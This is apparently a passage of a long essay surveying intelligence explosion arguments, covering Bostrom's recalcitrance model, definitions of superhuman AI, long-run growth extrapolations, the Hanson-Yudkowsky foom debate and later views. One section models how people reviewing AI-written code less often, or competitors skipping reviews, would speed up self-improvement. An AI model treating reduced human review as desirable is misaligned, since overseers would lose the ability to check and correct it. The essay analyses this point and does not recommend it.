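Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, asks how long it would take to get from human level to far beyond it. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, summarizes his answer in one equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The crossover comes when the system's own actions drive most of its further improvement.

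For example, suppose ten researchers are improving an AI system whose intelligence, I, is the number of researchers whose work it can do. I starts at 1, and the total effort is 10 + I. If ten researcher-years raise I by one, recalcitrance is 10, and I grows by (10 + I) / 10 units a year, which is 1.1 at the start. The crossover comes when I reaches 10. Growth is then 2 units a year, twice what the ten people would achieve alone.

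What happens on either side of the crossover depends on whether the system gets easier or harder to improve.

| Recalcitrance | Time for I to go from 1 to 10 (the crossover) | Time for I to go from 10 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10 | 6 years | 17 years |
| Falls as I rises (10 / I) | 1.7 years | 7 months |
| Rises with I (10 × I) | 30 years | 730 years |

If recalcitrance stays constant, the second tenfold gain takes longer than the first, and growth settles down to 10% a year. If recalcitrance falls, intelligence in the model reaches infinity after about 2.4 years. The crossover changes who does the work but causes no sudden jump itself, and whether an explosion follows depends on recalcitrance.

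The crossover need not come at human level. In this example it comes at ten times that level, and with a thousand people on the project and proportionally higher recalcitrance, it would come at a thousand times. A system below human level could also reach the crossover if its owners ran enough copies.

Bostrom expects optimization power, the effort put into making a machine more intelligent, to rise once the machine reaches human level, because its new abilities would attract interest and investment. He expects it to rise faster still once the machine contributes most of that effort itself. He also thinks recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the machine, may be low at that stage, partly because the machine could read the whole internet and the project could buy far more hardware. He concludes that going from human level to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and years,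 though he cannot rule out decades or centuries.

A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* asked why a machine that could read very fast would reach human level without having already read most of the internet. Large language models support this objection, because developers trained them on vast amounts of text while they were still well below human level at most things. Gains made before human level can't speed up growth after it.

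*Superintelligence 6* also uses Google to show how far ordinary companies are from the crossover. If Google's staff spend a couple of minutes a day on searches, or about 0.5% of their time, making search 10% faster saves 0.05% of their time, so Google's next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. That feedback is much too weak to notice. If Google's products also organized its employees' thoughts and did most of their other tasks, improving everything by 10% might make them close to 10% more productive.

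Bostrom's formula also applies to older ways of raising intelligence. Improvements in public health and diet have steeply diminishing returns. Genetic enhancement would get easier as methods improved and then harder again, and each round would have to wait for children to grow up. Recalcitrance is high for organizations, since the world puts enormous effort into improving them and becomes only a couple of percent more productive each year. On this account, the older processes differ from an explosion in how hard further gains are and in how much of the effort comes from the system being improved.

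### Four cases near the line

The criteria agree about a machine that surpasses everyone at everything and designs its own successor. They disagree about less tidy cases, such as these four:

- a machine that designs AI systems better than any person can but is otherwise less able than an average adult;
- uploads, meaning detailed simulations of particular human brains, running a thousand times as fast as the originals;
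- people whose genes scientists have altered to make them cleverer than anyone alive today;
- a human research team with AI tools that make it several times as productive.

| Case | Good's ultraintelligent machine | Vinge's superhuman intelligence | Chalmers's AI+ | Bostrom's crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine superhuman only at AI research | No | Unclear | No, but it could still start an explosion | Yes, once it does most of the research |
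| Fast uploads | Unclear | Yes, but "weak" | No | Yes, if they do most of the work of improving uploads |
| Genetically enhanced people | No | Yes | Open | Possible, but slow |
| Team with strong AI tools | No | Yes, if the link is close enough | Yes, if the tools count as part of the mind | Not while people do most of the work |

The research machine fails every test of general ability. It is not a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense either, because his definition, which *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* quotes, requires a system to outperform people in "virtually all domains of interest". Yet Chalmers shows that it could set off an explosion, with a second version of his argument that avoids the word "intelligence". This version needs one ability, such as programming, that lets a system with more of it build a system with more still. If other abilities we care about, such as scientific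 reasoning, rise along with programming, they will explode too. Chalmers says that whether they would is a substantive open question. If they did not, each system would be a better programmer than the last but no better at medicine or diplomacy.

Writers disagree most about fast uploads. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as separate, so an upload of an average person has average intelligence at any speed. Vinge calls such a mind "weakly" superhuman. He asks whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to a single human insight, and suspects that a weakly superhuman mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. But people, unlike dogs, do add to knowledge over a thousand years. A laboratory of uploads running at a thousand times human speed would do a thousand years of thinking each year, though its experiments would still take as long as anyone else's. A definition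 based on consequences should therefore include the uploads. A definition that requires each generation to be more intelligent than the last should exclude them until they find a way to make themselves more intelligent.

Genetically enhanced people meet Vinge's criterion because biology was one of his four routes to superhuman intelligence. Chalmers leaves it open whether a wholly biological brain could count as AI+. He sets the human baseline at the standards of his own time, so that it doesn't rise if future people become cleverer. He counts anyone who thinks partly with artificial parts, such as a brain implant, as artificial. He expects enhanced brains to be at best a first stage, since biology limits their speed and design. Good had proposed breeding geniuses as a fallback for achieving the same kind of progress. Thorstad's version of the hypothesis excludes genetically enhanced people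 because it concerns artificial agents that surpass their human creators.

The team with AI tools is the case closest to the present, and whether it crosses the line depends on what one counts as part of a mind. Chalmers and the philosopher Andy Clark have argued that a person's tools can be part of that person's mind, and Chalmers allows that a sufficiently extended mind could be AI+. Vinge guessed in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good computer workstation could get top marks on any written intelligence test. If he was right and a test score is enough to cross the line, such teams crossed it decades ago, and no intelligence explosion followed.

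### Human level is not a single point

Each of these criteria except the crossover assumes that a system can be ranked above or below people. But AI systems have uneven abilities. Computers outdid everyone at arithmetic long before they could hold a conversation.

Suppose people score 100 on both coding and long-term planning, and a system scores 150 on coding and 60 on planning. If the two abilities count equally, the system's average is 105, which is above human level. If planning counts twice as much as coding, its average is 90, which is below. Whether the system is above human level therefore depends on the weights, and nobody knows how to choose them. Ord points out that researchers also disagree about what the scores should measure. The AI researcher François Chollet, for instance, thinks that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills, rather than a collection of skills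 it already has.

The unevenness may persist as systems improve. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and Ord notes that performance may plateau where no such check exists. Even with unlimited computing efficiency, a machine might therefore become vastly superhuman in mathematics and programming without ever reaching human level in every respect.

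The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a related complaint, that any measure of intelligence people devise will be too centred on people. Chalmers replies that such a measure at least captures something people care about, so an intelligence explosion by that measure would still matter enormously. This supports the importance of his conclusion but doesn't specify where the human level lies.

People also hand work over to machines one task at a time. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* divides the work of improving AI into software, chip technology and chip production. It predicts that AI will automate software first, where the delays are shortest, and chip production last, because new factories take longest to build. An explosion could then happen through software alone, while people still built the factories, or it might require AI to improve chip technology too, or all three.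 In each case, AI would pass human level at different work and at a different time.

### The share of the research that AI does

A defender of the line can define it by how much of AI research the AI systems do, instead of by general human level. This avoids the problem of how to weight different abilities, since the relevant ones are whichever the research requires. It also suggests why the last stretch of automation might be special.

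Suppose the system contributes a share s of the total effort in Bostrom's formula. If recalcitrance stays the same, progress is 1 / (1 − s) times as fast as people alone could make it. With a share of 1%, progress is 1% faster. It is twice as fast at 50%, the crossover, ten times as fast at 90%, and a hundred times as fast at 99%. Going from 50% to 51% adds 2% to the speed, while going from 98% to 99% doubles it. So even if AI takes over the work gradually, most of the speedup may come near the end.

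The same formula describes the bottlenecks that worry Thorstad, and they show how fragile the result is. Software may help with most tasks but stall on a few, such as choosing which problems are worth a large training run, and speed would then stall too. People might also find ways to do without the tasks machines can't handle, which would shrink the obstacle without any machine passing human level at those tasks.

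The share of work done by machines can also be measured in tasks, working hours, lines of code or decisions, and a system that writes most of the code may make few of the decisions. Nor does the share account for people who keep working on tasks that machines could do better. Chalmers's argument concerns what a system is able to design, but the crossover depends on the work it actually does. A laboratory that doesn't trust its machines could therefore remain below the crossover long after the machines could have taken it past that point.

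Ord sets no threshold. He uses "recursive self-improvement" for everything from people doing almost all the work to machines doing all of it, including cases where the gains soon stop. His early examples include a 2016 method that used machine learning to find better ways of training neural networks and a 2022 system that found faster ways to multiply matrices, a basic operation in running those networks. In his usage, recursive self-improvement was already happening when AI did only a very small part of the research, and an intelligence explosion is one of its several possible outcomes.

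The broad definition suits his model, in which the growth rate climbs gradually from a human pace to a machine pace, with no break at human level. It also makes "recursive self-improvement" a weak description unless one also knows how much the machines speed up research, since the term covers both a 1% speed-up and a hundredfold one.

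## The view that it is one long acceleration

Ord's curve passes human level without a break, but it begins only when AI systems start to help with AI research. Other writers start much earlier, putting thinking machines on a curve that already includes the growth of science or the world economy, and sometimes the evolution of life too. On this view, a rapid rise in machine intelligence would continue an old pattern, and past growth could suggest roughly when to expect it and how fast it would go.

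### Condorcet's jury

The French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet wrote his *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind* while in hiding during the Revolution. It covers nine past epochs and predicts a tenth. He argued that progress speeds up because better science improves teaching and better teaching improves science. Ordinary people who finished school in the 1790s could know more mathematics than Newton, and he thought later generations could overtake the geniuses before them in the same way.

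*Nicolas de Condorcet and the First Intelligence Explosion Hypothesis* (Prasad 2019) credits Condorcet with the first mathematical model of an intelligence explosion. The mathematics comes from his earlier essay of 1785 on majority decisions. Suppose the members of a group judge independently whether a statement is true and vote honestly, and each has the same probability of being right, above one half. Then the majority is more likely to be right than wrong, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each person is right 60% of the time, a majority vote among 11 people is right about 75% of the time, and among 101 people about 98%. The effect reverses below one half, so if each person is right only 40% of the time, the vote of 101 people is right about 2% of the time.

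This becomes a loop once better decisions improve the people making them. Condorcet thought that a society that judged well would teach well, making each person more likely to judge correctly, and would have better medicine, which would increase the population. He therefore favoured schooling for everybody, votes regardless of race or sex, and voting by post, so that people would make up their own minds instead of following a faction. He knew that limited resources might stop the population from growing, but thought that increasing knowledge could keep progress going.

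In Condorcet's process, as in Good's, whatever does the improving is itself improved. But each round takes as long as schooling a generation, and the pupils' brains are much the same as their teachers', although Condorcet hoped that education might eventually improve the body as well. His process is a form of cumulative culture. The theorem also covers only the choice between two answers to an existing question. A large enough crowd would reliably pick the better of two steam engines, but the theorem doesn't explain how anyone would invent either. And accuracy cannot rise above 100%. Going from 11 voters to 101 adds about 23 percentage points, and all further voters can add only two more. Prasad suggests calling this limit "Condorcet's singularity", though growth that levels off is nearly the opposite of growth that runs to infinity.

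The link between the theorem and the history is largely Prasad's reconstruction. He admits that the *Sketch* has no quantitative model, and explains that Condorcet was writing for general readers and died in prison before he could publish the proofs he had promised. In *Back to the Future* (2017), Prasad supplies his own model, in which a group votes on a series of statements. Every voter's accuracy on the next statement rises by some factor when the majority is right and falls by the same factor when it is wrong. He concludes that if voters' accuracy starts above one half, their expected accuracy approaches one.

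His conditions limit how large each gain can be but require only that it be greater than zero, so accuracy can level off well below 100%. If voters start at 60% and their accuracy improves by a tenth after the first vote, a twentieth after the second, a fortieth after the third and so on, they never get beyond 73%, even if the majority is right every time. Good's argument doesn't set a minimum gain either.

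Thomas Malthus attacked the *Sketch* in 1798, accusing Condorcet, among other things, of assuming that knowledge would keep growing geometrically because it had done so in the past. Prasad replies that Malthus was not aware of the jury theorem, which gives a reason for the growth beyond the past record. The reply is fair, but that reason depends on independent, honest voters who are right more often than not, and such voters aren't guaranteed. Malthus's objection also applies to everyone who has since extrapolated from past growth in the same way.

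### From von Neumann's remark to Kurzweil's law

In a 1958 memorial tribute to von Neumann, Ulam used one sentence to report a conversation between them. It says that history seems to be nearing an "essential singularity", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. In mathematics, a function takes on almost every possible value close to an essential singularity, rather than simply growing to infinity, so the phrase suits an unpredictable future better than an infinitely fast one. Ulam may not have meant it so exactly. He gives no curve, date or mechanism, and he doesn't mention intelligent machines.

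In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil treats biological evolution and technology as parts of a single process in which each stage uses the methods the previous stage produced. Evolution sped up once DNA could record what worked, and it eventually produced a species that makes tools and uses them to make better ones. He adds a second feedback loop, in which a process that becomes more productive attracts more resources, so the rate of exponential growth itself grows. He therefore expected the twenty-first century to bring roughly 20,000 years of progress, measured at the pace of the year 2000.

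The connection between evolution and technology is the weakest part of this account. Better brains did very little to speed up natural selection. Instead, people took over from evolution with a different and much faster process. The acceleration Kurzweil describes is therefore partly a change of process, and one such change is weak evidence that another will follow on schedule.

Although the curve is continuous, Kurzweil calls only one stretch of it the "singularity". In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he dates it to 2045, when he expects the non-biological intelligence created that year to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence at the time he was writing. Like Good, he gives this period a special name, but he sees it as the steepest part of a process that began with the first atoms and molecules. He assumes that the same law of growth will hold when machines take over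 the research, an assumption Yudkowsky questioned.

### A chart that always points to the present

Kurzweil's best-known evidence is a chart of important events, from the origin of life through the first mammals and the first cities to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step along them multiplies the time by ten. The points lie close to a straight line that runs down towards the present.

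The biologist PZ Myers objected that Kurzweil had picked many of the early events arbitrarily. Counting every major group of animals as a separate event, rather than lumping them together, shortens the gaps in the distant past. Other critics object to the log-log axes, which make almost any series that thins out towards the past look like a straight line.

The choice of events can be enough to produce the line. Suppose a historian picks one notable event from about 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000, one from 100 and one from 10. The gaps are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, and the points lie exactly on a straight line. A historian in 1500 who chose events in the same way, counting back from 1500, would get the same line and conclude that change was about to become infinitely fast. The writer Kevin Kelly made this objection in 2006. Because the chart measures time backwards from the present, the singularity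 always falls at the date when someone draws the chart.

Kurzweil responded to the charge that he had chosen events to fit his trend by plotting fifteen lists of key events from other sources, among them the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The lists scatter around much the same line, which is good evidence against that charge. They don't rule out a bias shared by all fifteen compilers, who lived in the twentieth century and knew far more about recent events than remote ones. Schmidhuber, who found a similar pattern in his own list of events, warned that memory alone could create an illusion of acceleration. Theodore Modis, the forecaster who had assembled the lists, fitted an S-shaped curve to them and concluded that the pace of change was close to its peak.

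### Hanson's growth modes

Economic output is a better test than lists of events because people have at least tried to measure it. According to an Open Philanthropy study of long-run growth, Hanson was the first to fit curves to output over a very long span, whereas Kremer used population. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* gives two possible explanations for why growth has been far faster since the Industrial Revolution. Either growth has accelerated continuously or a new kind of growth began, and such data don't settle which.

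*Hyperbolic growth* takes the view that growth is one long acceleration. It projects that the world economy completes a 20-year doubling in 2025, doubles again in the 10 years to 2035, and by 2043 doubles in six months. One merit of this view is that it could soon be proved wrong. A doubling between 2025 and 2035 needs growth of about 7% a year, and Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* notes that the growth rate has been roughly constant since 1900. Open Philanthropy answers this kind of evidence by arguing that earlier slowdowns also ended in bursts of innovation, such as the Enlightenment.

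Hanson takes the second view. He fitted a single hyperbola and a sum of four exponentials to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. The best hyperbola had an average error of 10% and predicted infinite output in 2004. The four exponentials had an average error of 1.8%. A model with more parameters usually fits better, and the four exponentials have eight, while a hyperbola has two or three. Still, 2004 passed without the runaway growth that the hyperbola predicted.

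His preferred version uses three exponentials and lets each new way of growing either replace the old one or work alongside it. He puts the growth of the largest animal brains first in the series because he thinks an economy could not begin until there was a land animal with hands and a large brain.

| What grows | Doubling time | Speed compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 34 million years | |
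| Hunting economy | 224,000 years | 150 times |
| Farming economy | 909 years | 250 times |
| Industrial economy | 15 years so far | 60 times |
| Industrial economy, once fully established | 6.3 years (estimate) | 144 times the farming rate |

Hanson suggests that a new mode of growth starts in a small sector and overtakes the rest of the economy. For example, if a thousandth of the economy doubles every year while the rest doubles every 15 years, the small sector becomes the larger in less than 11 years. A faster mode may have been impossible until the economy was large or dense enough to support it, as farming was until people knew enough about plants and animals to live in one place. Ordinary innovations, even computers, spread within a mode without changing its speed. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), Hanson notes that no single technology had much effect on world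 output between 1950 and 2003, and that growth did not accelerate over those years. This is evidence for separate modes and against Kurzweil's smooth acceleration.

The evidence for steady growth within the early modes is thin. The hunting economy's rate depends mainly on population estimates of about 10,000 two million years ago and half a million about 750,000 years ago, and on the four million people alive when farming began. The genetic study behind the first estimate found only that exponential growth could not be rejected, which is weaker than finding that growth was exponential. IEEE Spectrum's *Singular Simplicity* attributes the steep rise after 1750 to the spread of capitalism, and objects that new markets and a finer division of labour are not the same as technological progress. They are even less like growth in intelligence.

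### The size of the next jump

Hanson calls each switch to a faster mode a "singularity", so in his usage there have already been at least two, the arrival of farming and the arrival of industry. To estimate a third, he assumes that the next jump will be about as large as the earlier ones. The economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years in the age of hunting and every 900 years in the age of farming, and it has doubled every 15 years since industry took hold. Growth therefore sped up by a factor of about 280 and then by a factor of about 60. Another jump by a factor of 60 would cut the doubling time from 15 years to three months, and a jump by a factor of 280 would cut it to a little under three weeks.

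Hanson's article gives "a week to a month", which does not follow from these figures. That estimate probably comes from his earlier paper, where the industrial economy has an underlying doubling time of 6.3 years. Dividing that by the jumps in the same model gives between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. The simple sum of exponentials gave a range from about 18 days to four years. So even if the pattern holds, the forecast depends heavily on which model describes the past, and the precise-looking answers are based on very few jumps.

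Hanson's preferred model puts the midpoint of industry's takeover in 2020, when growth should be halfway between the farming rate and the full industrial rate, or nearly 6% a year. In the decade before 2020 the world economy grew by roughly 3% a year. Hanson himself had seen the model forecast poorly when he refitted his models to data that stopped in 1900. It predicted that output would grow only 22-fold in the next hundred years, while the sum of exponentials predicted 35-fold and the actual growth was 37-fold. He concluded that his estimates of growth rates were more reliable than his estimates of timing.

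The timing of the next switch is similarly vague. The hunting economy doubled about nine times and the farming economy about seven. The industrial economy had doubled ten times by 2008, so by that comparison a new mode was overdue. If it instead doubles 16 times, as brains did, the next switch would come around 2075.

Hanson then asks what could speed up the whole economy, given that farming, energy, transport and other sectors are each only a small share of it. His answer is machines that can replace human workers, because wages account for about two thirds of income in rich countries. He guessed that the first such machines would be uploads of particular human brains, which he calls emulations. People could copy these workers instead of raising them, and the cost of a worker would fall as fast as the cost of computing. He stresses that this forecast does not depend on how quickly machine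 intelligence increases, because machines as clever as people would be enough. This is the largest difference between Hanson's singularity and Good's explosion, which requires machines to design better machines.

### The dispute over extrapolation

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects a dispute the two carried on in blog posts in 2008 and in person in 2011. "Foom" is their word for an AI that improves itself so quickly that it soon dominates everything else. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and he took Yudkowsky's estimate to be more than 10%.

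Hanson opened with an imaginary company whose tools help it make better tools, until it is productive enough to take over most industries. He then described Douglas Engelbart's attempt at something similar. Engelbart understood by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding a few years later and never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson thought this was because good tools require thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, and he asked why a small group of AI minds would not need the same.

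The comparison of Engelbart's computer mouse with a self-improving AI flabbergasted Yudkowsky. He cared about how fast a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next step. Engelbart's tools fed back into the work only through people, whose brains stayed the same.

This reflected a disagreement about how to forecast. Hanson recommended what psychologists call the outside view. People are usually too optimistic about when they will finish their Christmas shopping, and imagining the details makes their estimates worse. Asking when they finished last year gives a better estimate. Hanson said we should likewise set aside stories about how machine intelligence will arrive and look at how earlier transitions went.

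Yudkowsky accepted this for problems that resemble earlier ones, but he thought it failed where the underlying causes change. He supported the point with an argument from economics, the Lucas critique. For some years economists had observed that unemployment was lower when inflation was higher. The American central bank then allowed more inflation to reduce unemployment. Employers and workers came to expect the inflation, and the old relationship shifted. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that economists can't use a regularity of this kind to predict the effects of a new policy, because the regularity depends on behaviour that the policy will change. He said they should instead model whatever produces it.

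Applied to Hanson's series, the argument is that hunters, farmers and engineers all had much the same brains, running at the same speed, so the doubling times of 900 and 15 years reflect what such brains can do with farms and with factories. If machines replace those brains, there is no reason to expect growth to follow the old series, or Moore's law to keep its old pace. Yudkowsky claimed only that growth would get faster, and refused to give a doubling time.

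He also compared two candidates for the next great invention. If it were a series of drugs that each raised everyone's IQ by five points, he could believe that the economy would then double about every seven years. If it were an AI that redesigned itself from top to bottom, he would expect something much faster than a doubling every month. A method that predicts a doubling time of one month in both cases is wrong in at least one of them.

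Hanson replied that his forecast was unconditional. He claimed only that the next innovation, whatever it turned out to be, would probably resemble the last few, not that every possible innovation would have the same effect. This answers the charge of inconsistency. But a forecaster who learns that the next innovation is a self-improving AI has to revise the estimate, and cannot base the revision on past transitions, because none of them involved a self-improving AI.

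#### Hanson's test against history

Hanson's best reply was to ask whether Yudkowsky's theory fitted the past. Yudkowsky had said that progress in life and culture speeds up when an innovation changes the process that produces improvements, as sex changed natural selection and writing and science changed culture. If so, Hanson argued, growth should have jumped most when human culture arrived, and next most with writing and science.

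Hanson found little sign of this. Of five main events in the early fossil record, from the first cells to the first animals with many cells, perhaps two fit Yudkowsky's scheme. The jumps to humans, farming and industry look similar in size. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote didn't help anyone grow food. Scientific thinking had appeared in many places without starting an industrial revolution. He guessed that industry had to wait for networks of specialists, which only a large and dense economy could support.

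Yudkowsky answered that the right thing to measure was how fast better designs appear, not growth in numbers. A new breed of wolf that spends 10% more energy and hunts 20% better may replace the old breed and leave fewer wolves, if the supply of prey is fixed. Natural selection has then improved the design while the population has shrunk. Farming mattered to him because it multiplied the number of people and freed some of them to specialize, after which townspeople invented writing. He admitted that it was difficult to connect the rate of design improvement to anything visible in the fossil record.

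That admission weakens Yudkowsky's case. If his theory doesn't predict what the record should look like, the record can't support it, as Hanson told him. Yudkowsky thought he needed less support than Hanson did, because he was asking only whether growth would speed up a great deal, not what its doubling time would be. This argument holds for the direction of the change, but it is less convincing for the claim that one AI would get far ahead of everyone else, because supporting that claim requires some idea of how large the gains are and how quickly they come.

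Critics disputed Hanson's choice of comparisons. Yudkowsky complained that using one word, "singularity", for brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI almost assumed the conclusion. He thought that only the beginning of life was an event on a comparable scale, and that nobody who had watched the lifeless universe for billions of years could have predicted squirrels by extending a trend. Another participant classed the singularity with beliefs that a new world is coming, which have so far always been wrong. Hanson defended his choice by saying that economists had tested their concepts of growth on many cases over decades. Asked how surprised he would be if the series did not continue, he put the probability of that between a quarter and a half.

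#### What they agreed on

Later summaries make the two men sound further apart on speed than they were. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Hanson as expecting a gradual change, like the agricultural and industrial revolutions. But Hanson wrote in IEEE Spectrum that if the next transition resembled the industrial one, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable change, and might grow a million-fold in the two years after that. He thought the change would be gradual in the sense that the gains would be spread over a whole economy. A reaction published on Econlib in 2013 agrees with him on this point, if superintelligence arrives at all, and expresses surprise that he found superintelligence plausible.

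Much of their disagreement about extrapolation comes from the kind of machine each had in mind. Hanson expected emulations, which are human brains copied onto computers. An economy of emulations would have far more workers, and they would work faster, but they would still think like humans, so there is some reason to expect a familiar kind of growth. Yudkowsky expected programmers to write an AI that could read and rewrite its own code. In that case the mind's basic design, which had stayed fixed through every earlier transition, would start to change, and the Lucas critique would fully apply.

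Developers train today's most capable AI systems on human text and can copy them as freely as Hanson's emulations. But these systems aren't copies of anyone's brain, and nobody can yet rewrite them line by line as Yudkowsky imagined. If their main effect is to supply more workers of roughly human ability, past economic growth is a reasonable but rough guide to what follows. It becomes a poor guide to the extent that these systems make their successors think better.

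## The view that intelligence explosions have already happened

Hanson put brains, farming and industry in one series because of how fast each grew. Other writers apply Good's term to the past because, they argue, intelligence has long been improving itself, regardless of the shape of the growth curve. The programmer Tim Tyler thinks a single explosion began with the first brains and is still going on. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas count several past explosions and expect another. Chollet starts from much the same premise about self-improvement but concludes that no explosion will happen.

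### Tyler's self-modifying civilization

Good tied the explosion to a machine that far surpasses everyone at everything. In *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, Tyler objects that this definition doesn't "carve nature at the joints", meaning that it draws a boundary where nature has none. His argument goes like this:

1. An explosion of Good's type doesn't require an ultraintelligent machine. It requires only an intelligent system that can modify its own algorithm.
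2. People and their machines together form one intelligent system, which Tyler calls the "man-machine symbiosis".
3. This system already modifies itself, because machines help to design machines. Nobody could design a modern processor without computers.
4. So the explosion is already happening.

For the second step, Tyler borrows from Yudkowsky, who allowed that an explosion could also involve people who connect their brains to computers and use the extra intelligence to design better connections. Tyler replies that keyboards, mice, eyes and hands have connected our brains to computers for decades.

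He supports the third step with the history of programming. When he started, he wrote machine code for a computer with 32K of memory. The screen used most of it, and he spent much of his time squeezing programs into the rest. High-level languages now do that work. Other tools rearrange code without changing what it does, find errors and run tests. He expects machines to take over more and more of programming, including changes to their own code.

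A critic could answer that the loop hasn't closed yet, because people design today's machines and individual people aren't getting any cleverer. Tyler calls this a fallacy, because networks of people, helped by machines, do the designing, and both the networks and the machines are improving. Jebari and Lundborg would say that techne is growing while intelligence stays much the same.

The first step is the weakest, because a system can modify itself without any of Good's "type II" learning. Many companies reorganize every few years, but few become noticeably better at reorganizing. Tyler's symbiosis gets somewhat better at improving itself because better processors help engineers design the next ones, but only its machines can get faster at thinking.

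#### How people would leave the loop

Tyler doesn't expect a jump when people leave the design process. By then, he argues, machines will be writing most of the code, so progress will already be fast. He also expects people to keep checking the machines' code, regularly at first and less often as they gain confidence in it.

A gradual exit like this can still speed up progress a great deal. Suppose the machines need one day to write a new version of their software and people need five days to review it. If people review every version, each one takes six days. If they review one in ten, ten versions take 15 days, or a day and a half each. If they review one in a hundred, each version takes just over a day on average, and progress is nearly six times as fast as at the start. If the machines needed only a tenth of a day to write a version, the same reduction in review would make progress 34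 times as fast. The faster the machines are, the more of the speedup comes from people reviewing less.

Tyler is probably right that nobody will be able to name the day on which people left, but that doesn't mean the change will be mild. How abrupt it is would depend on how quickly reviewers came to trust the machines, and on whether competitors who skipped the reviews pressured everyone else to do the same.

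#### Back to the first brains

Tyler dates the start of the explosion to the first brains, because a brain can simulate an action before the body performs it. Non-genetic inheritance, tools and, much later, the internet sped it up further. He treats all this as part of a larger "technology explosion", which he says is another name for evolution.

The engineer Eric Drexler once asked for proof that an intelligent self-improving system can exist, and Tyler offers civilization as the proof. This is a reasonable answer, but civilization has improved itself while human brains stayed the same, so it shows only that such a system can exist and improve at civilization's pace.

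### Explosions as new social units

In March 2026, Evans and colleagues argued that each earlier intelligence explosion produced a new social unit that could think in ways its members couldn't, and that none came from better individual brains. They consider the usual picture of the singularity, in which one enormous mind raises itself to godlike intelligence, almost certainly wrong.

Proponents of this view give three examples. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, not with the difficulty of the habitat. Language then started Tomasello's cultural ratchet, in which each generation builds on the knowledge of earlier ones. Finally, writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate over periods longer than their members' lives. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their role in the wider economy, so the system was, in practice, more intelligent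 than the scribe.

Evans and colleagues place AI next in this sequence because language models inherit what human culture has accumulated. They expect further growth to come from "centaurs", mixed groups of people and AI systems. An AI agent can already copy itself, hand subtasks to the copies and combine the results. A copy that gets stuck could set up its own group and dissolve it once the problem is solved. They imagine intelligence growing the way a city does, with eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions of agents.

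The primate example doesn't fit their rule. The social brain hypothesis, which they cite for it, holds that life in larger groups favoured larger brains. In that case social life would be the cause, but the upgrade would still be to individual brains. Tattersall and colleagues doubted that social interaction drove brain growth in hominins. Language may also involve a change in the brain, since no other ape has learned to talk. Only writing and institutions clearly arose without a change in people's brains.

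### Major evolutionary transitions

Evans and colleagues compare their explosions to the major transitions in evolution, an idea that the biologists Eörs Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith set out in 1995. In a typical transition, units that once reproduced on their own become parts of a larger whole and can then reproduce only through it. Independent genes joined into chromosomes, single cells into animals and plants, and solitary insects into colonies with a queen and sterile workers. The complex cell arose when one microbe began living inside another. Szathmáry and Maynard Smith also considered new ways of storing and passing on information, so their list ends with human language.

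The comparison has some merit. A major transition creates a new kind of unit on which selection can act, and the new unit can do things that its parts could not, even if none of the parts becomes more intelligent.

But most of the examples in Evans and colleagues' history are not transitions in the strict sense. A Sumerian scribe could have children without the grain office. An institution can also quickly change its rules, staff and purpose, which no animal can do with its cells. Language has the best claim of the three, because of the part of the theory about information.

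Biologists have asked the same question about AI with stricter criteria. Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, consider whether people and AI might come to depend on each other so deeply that they form a single evolutionary individual. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, human-AI systems would have to vary, reproduce and pass on their organization, so that selection acted on the combination. Using a chatbot at work doesn't meet that condition. It would come closer if parents raised a child with a particular AI system, and the child then did better and raised their own children with a descendant of that system.

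This process is slow because it works through human generations. If the next explosion were a major transition in the biologists' sense, it would be far too slow to resemble Good's. We can learn from the comparison about the form of the result, but very little about the speed of the change.

### What goes on inside a reasoning model

Evans and colleagues also offer evidence from present-day reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long chain of thought before they answer. According to *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which Evans and Agüera y Arcas co-wrote, these chains of thought resemble a conversation among several people, and the resemblance helps the models reason.

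The researchers gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four conventional models, then used another language model to evaluate the text they produced. After adjustment for length, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was about 35 percentage points more likely than that of DeepSeek-V3, its conventional counterpart, to contain a question followed by its answer, and 21 points more likely to contain a change of perspective. The evaluation also found more variety of personality and expertise among the "voices" in the reasoning models' text.

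Two experiments tested for causation. In one, the researchers found a pattern of activity in a much smaller model that accompanies expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!". They tested the model on 1,024 puzzles that required combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Artificially strengthening the pattern raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and weakening it lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

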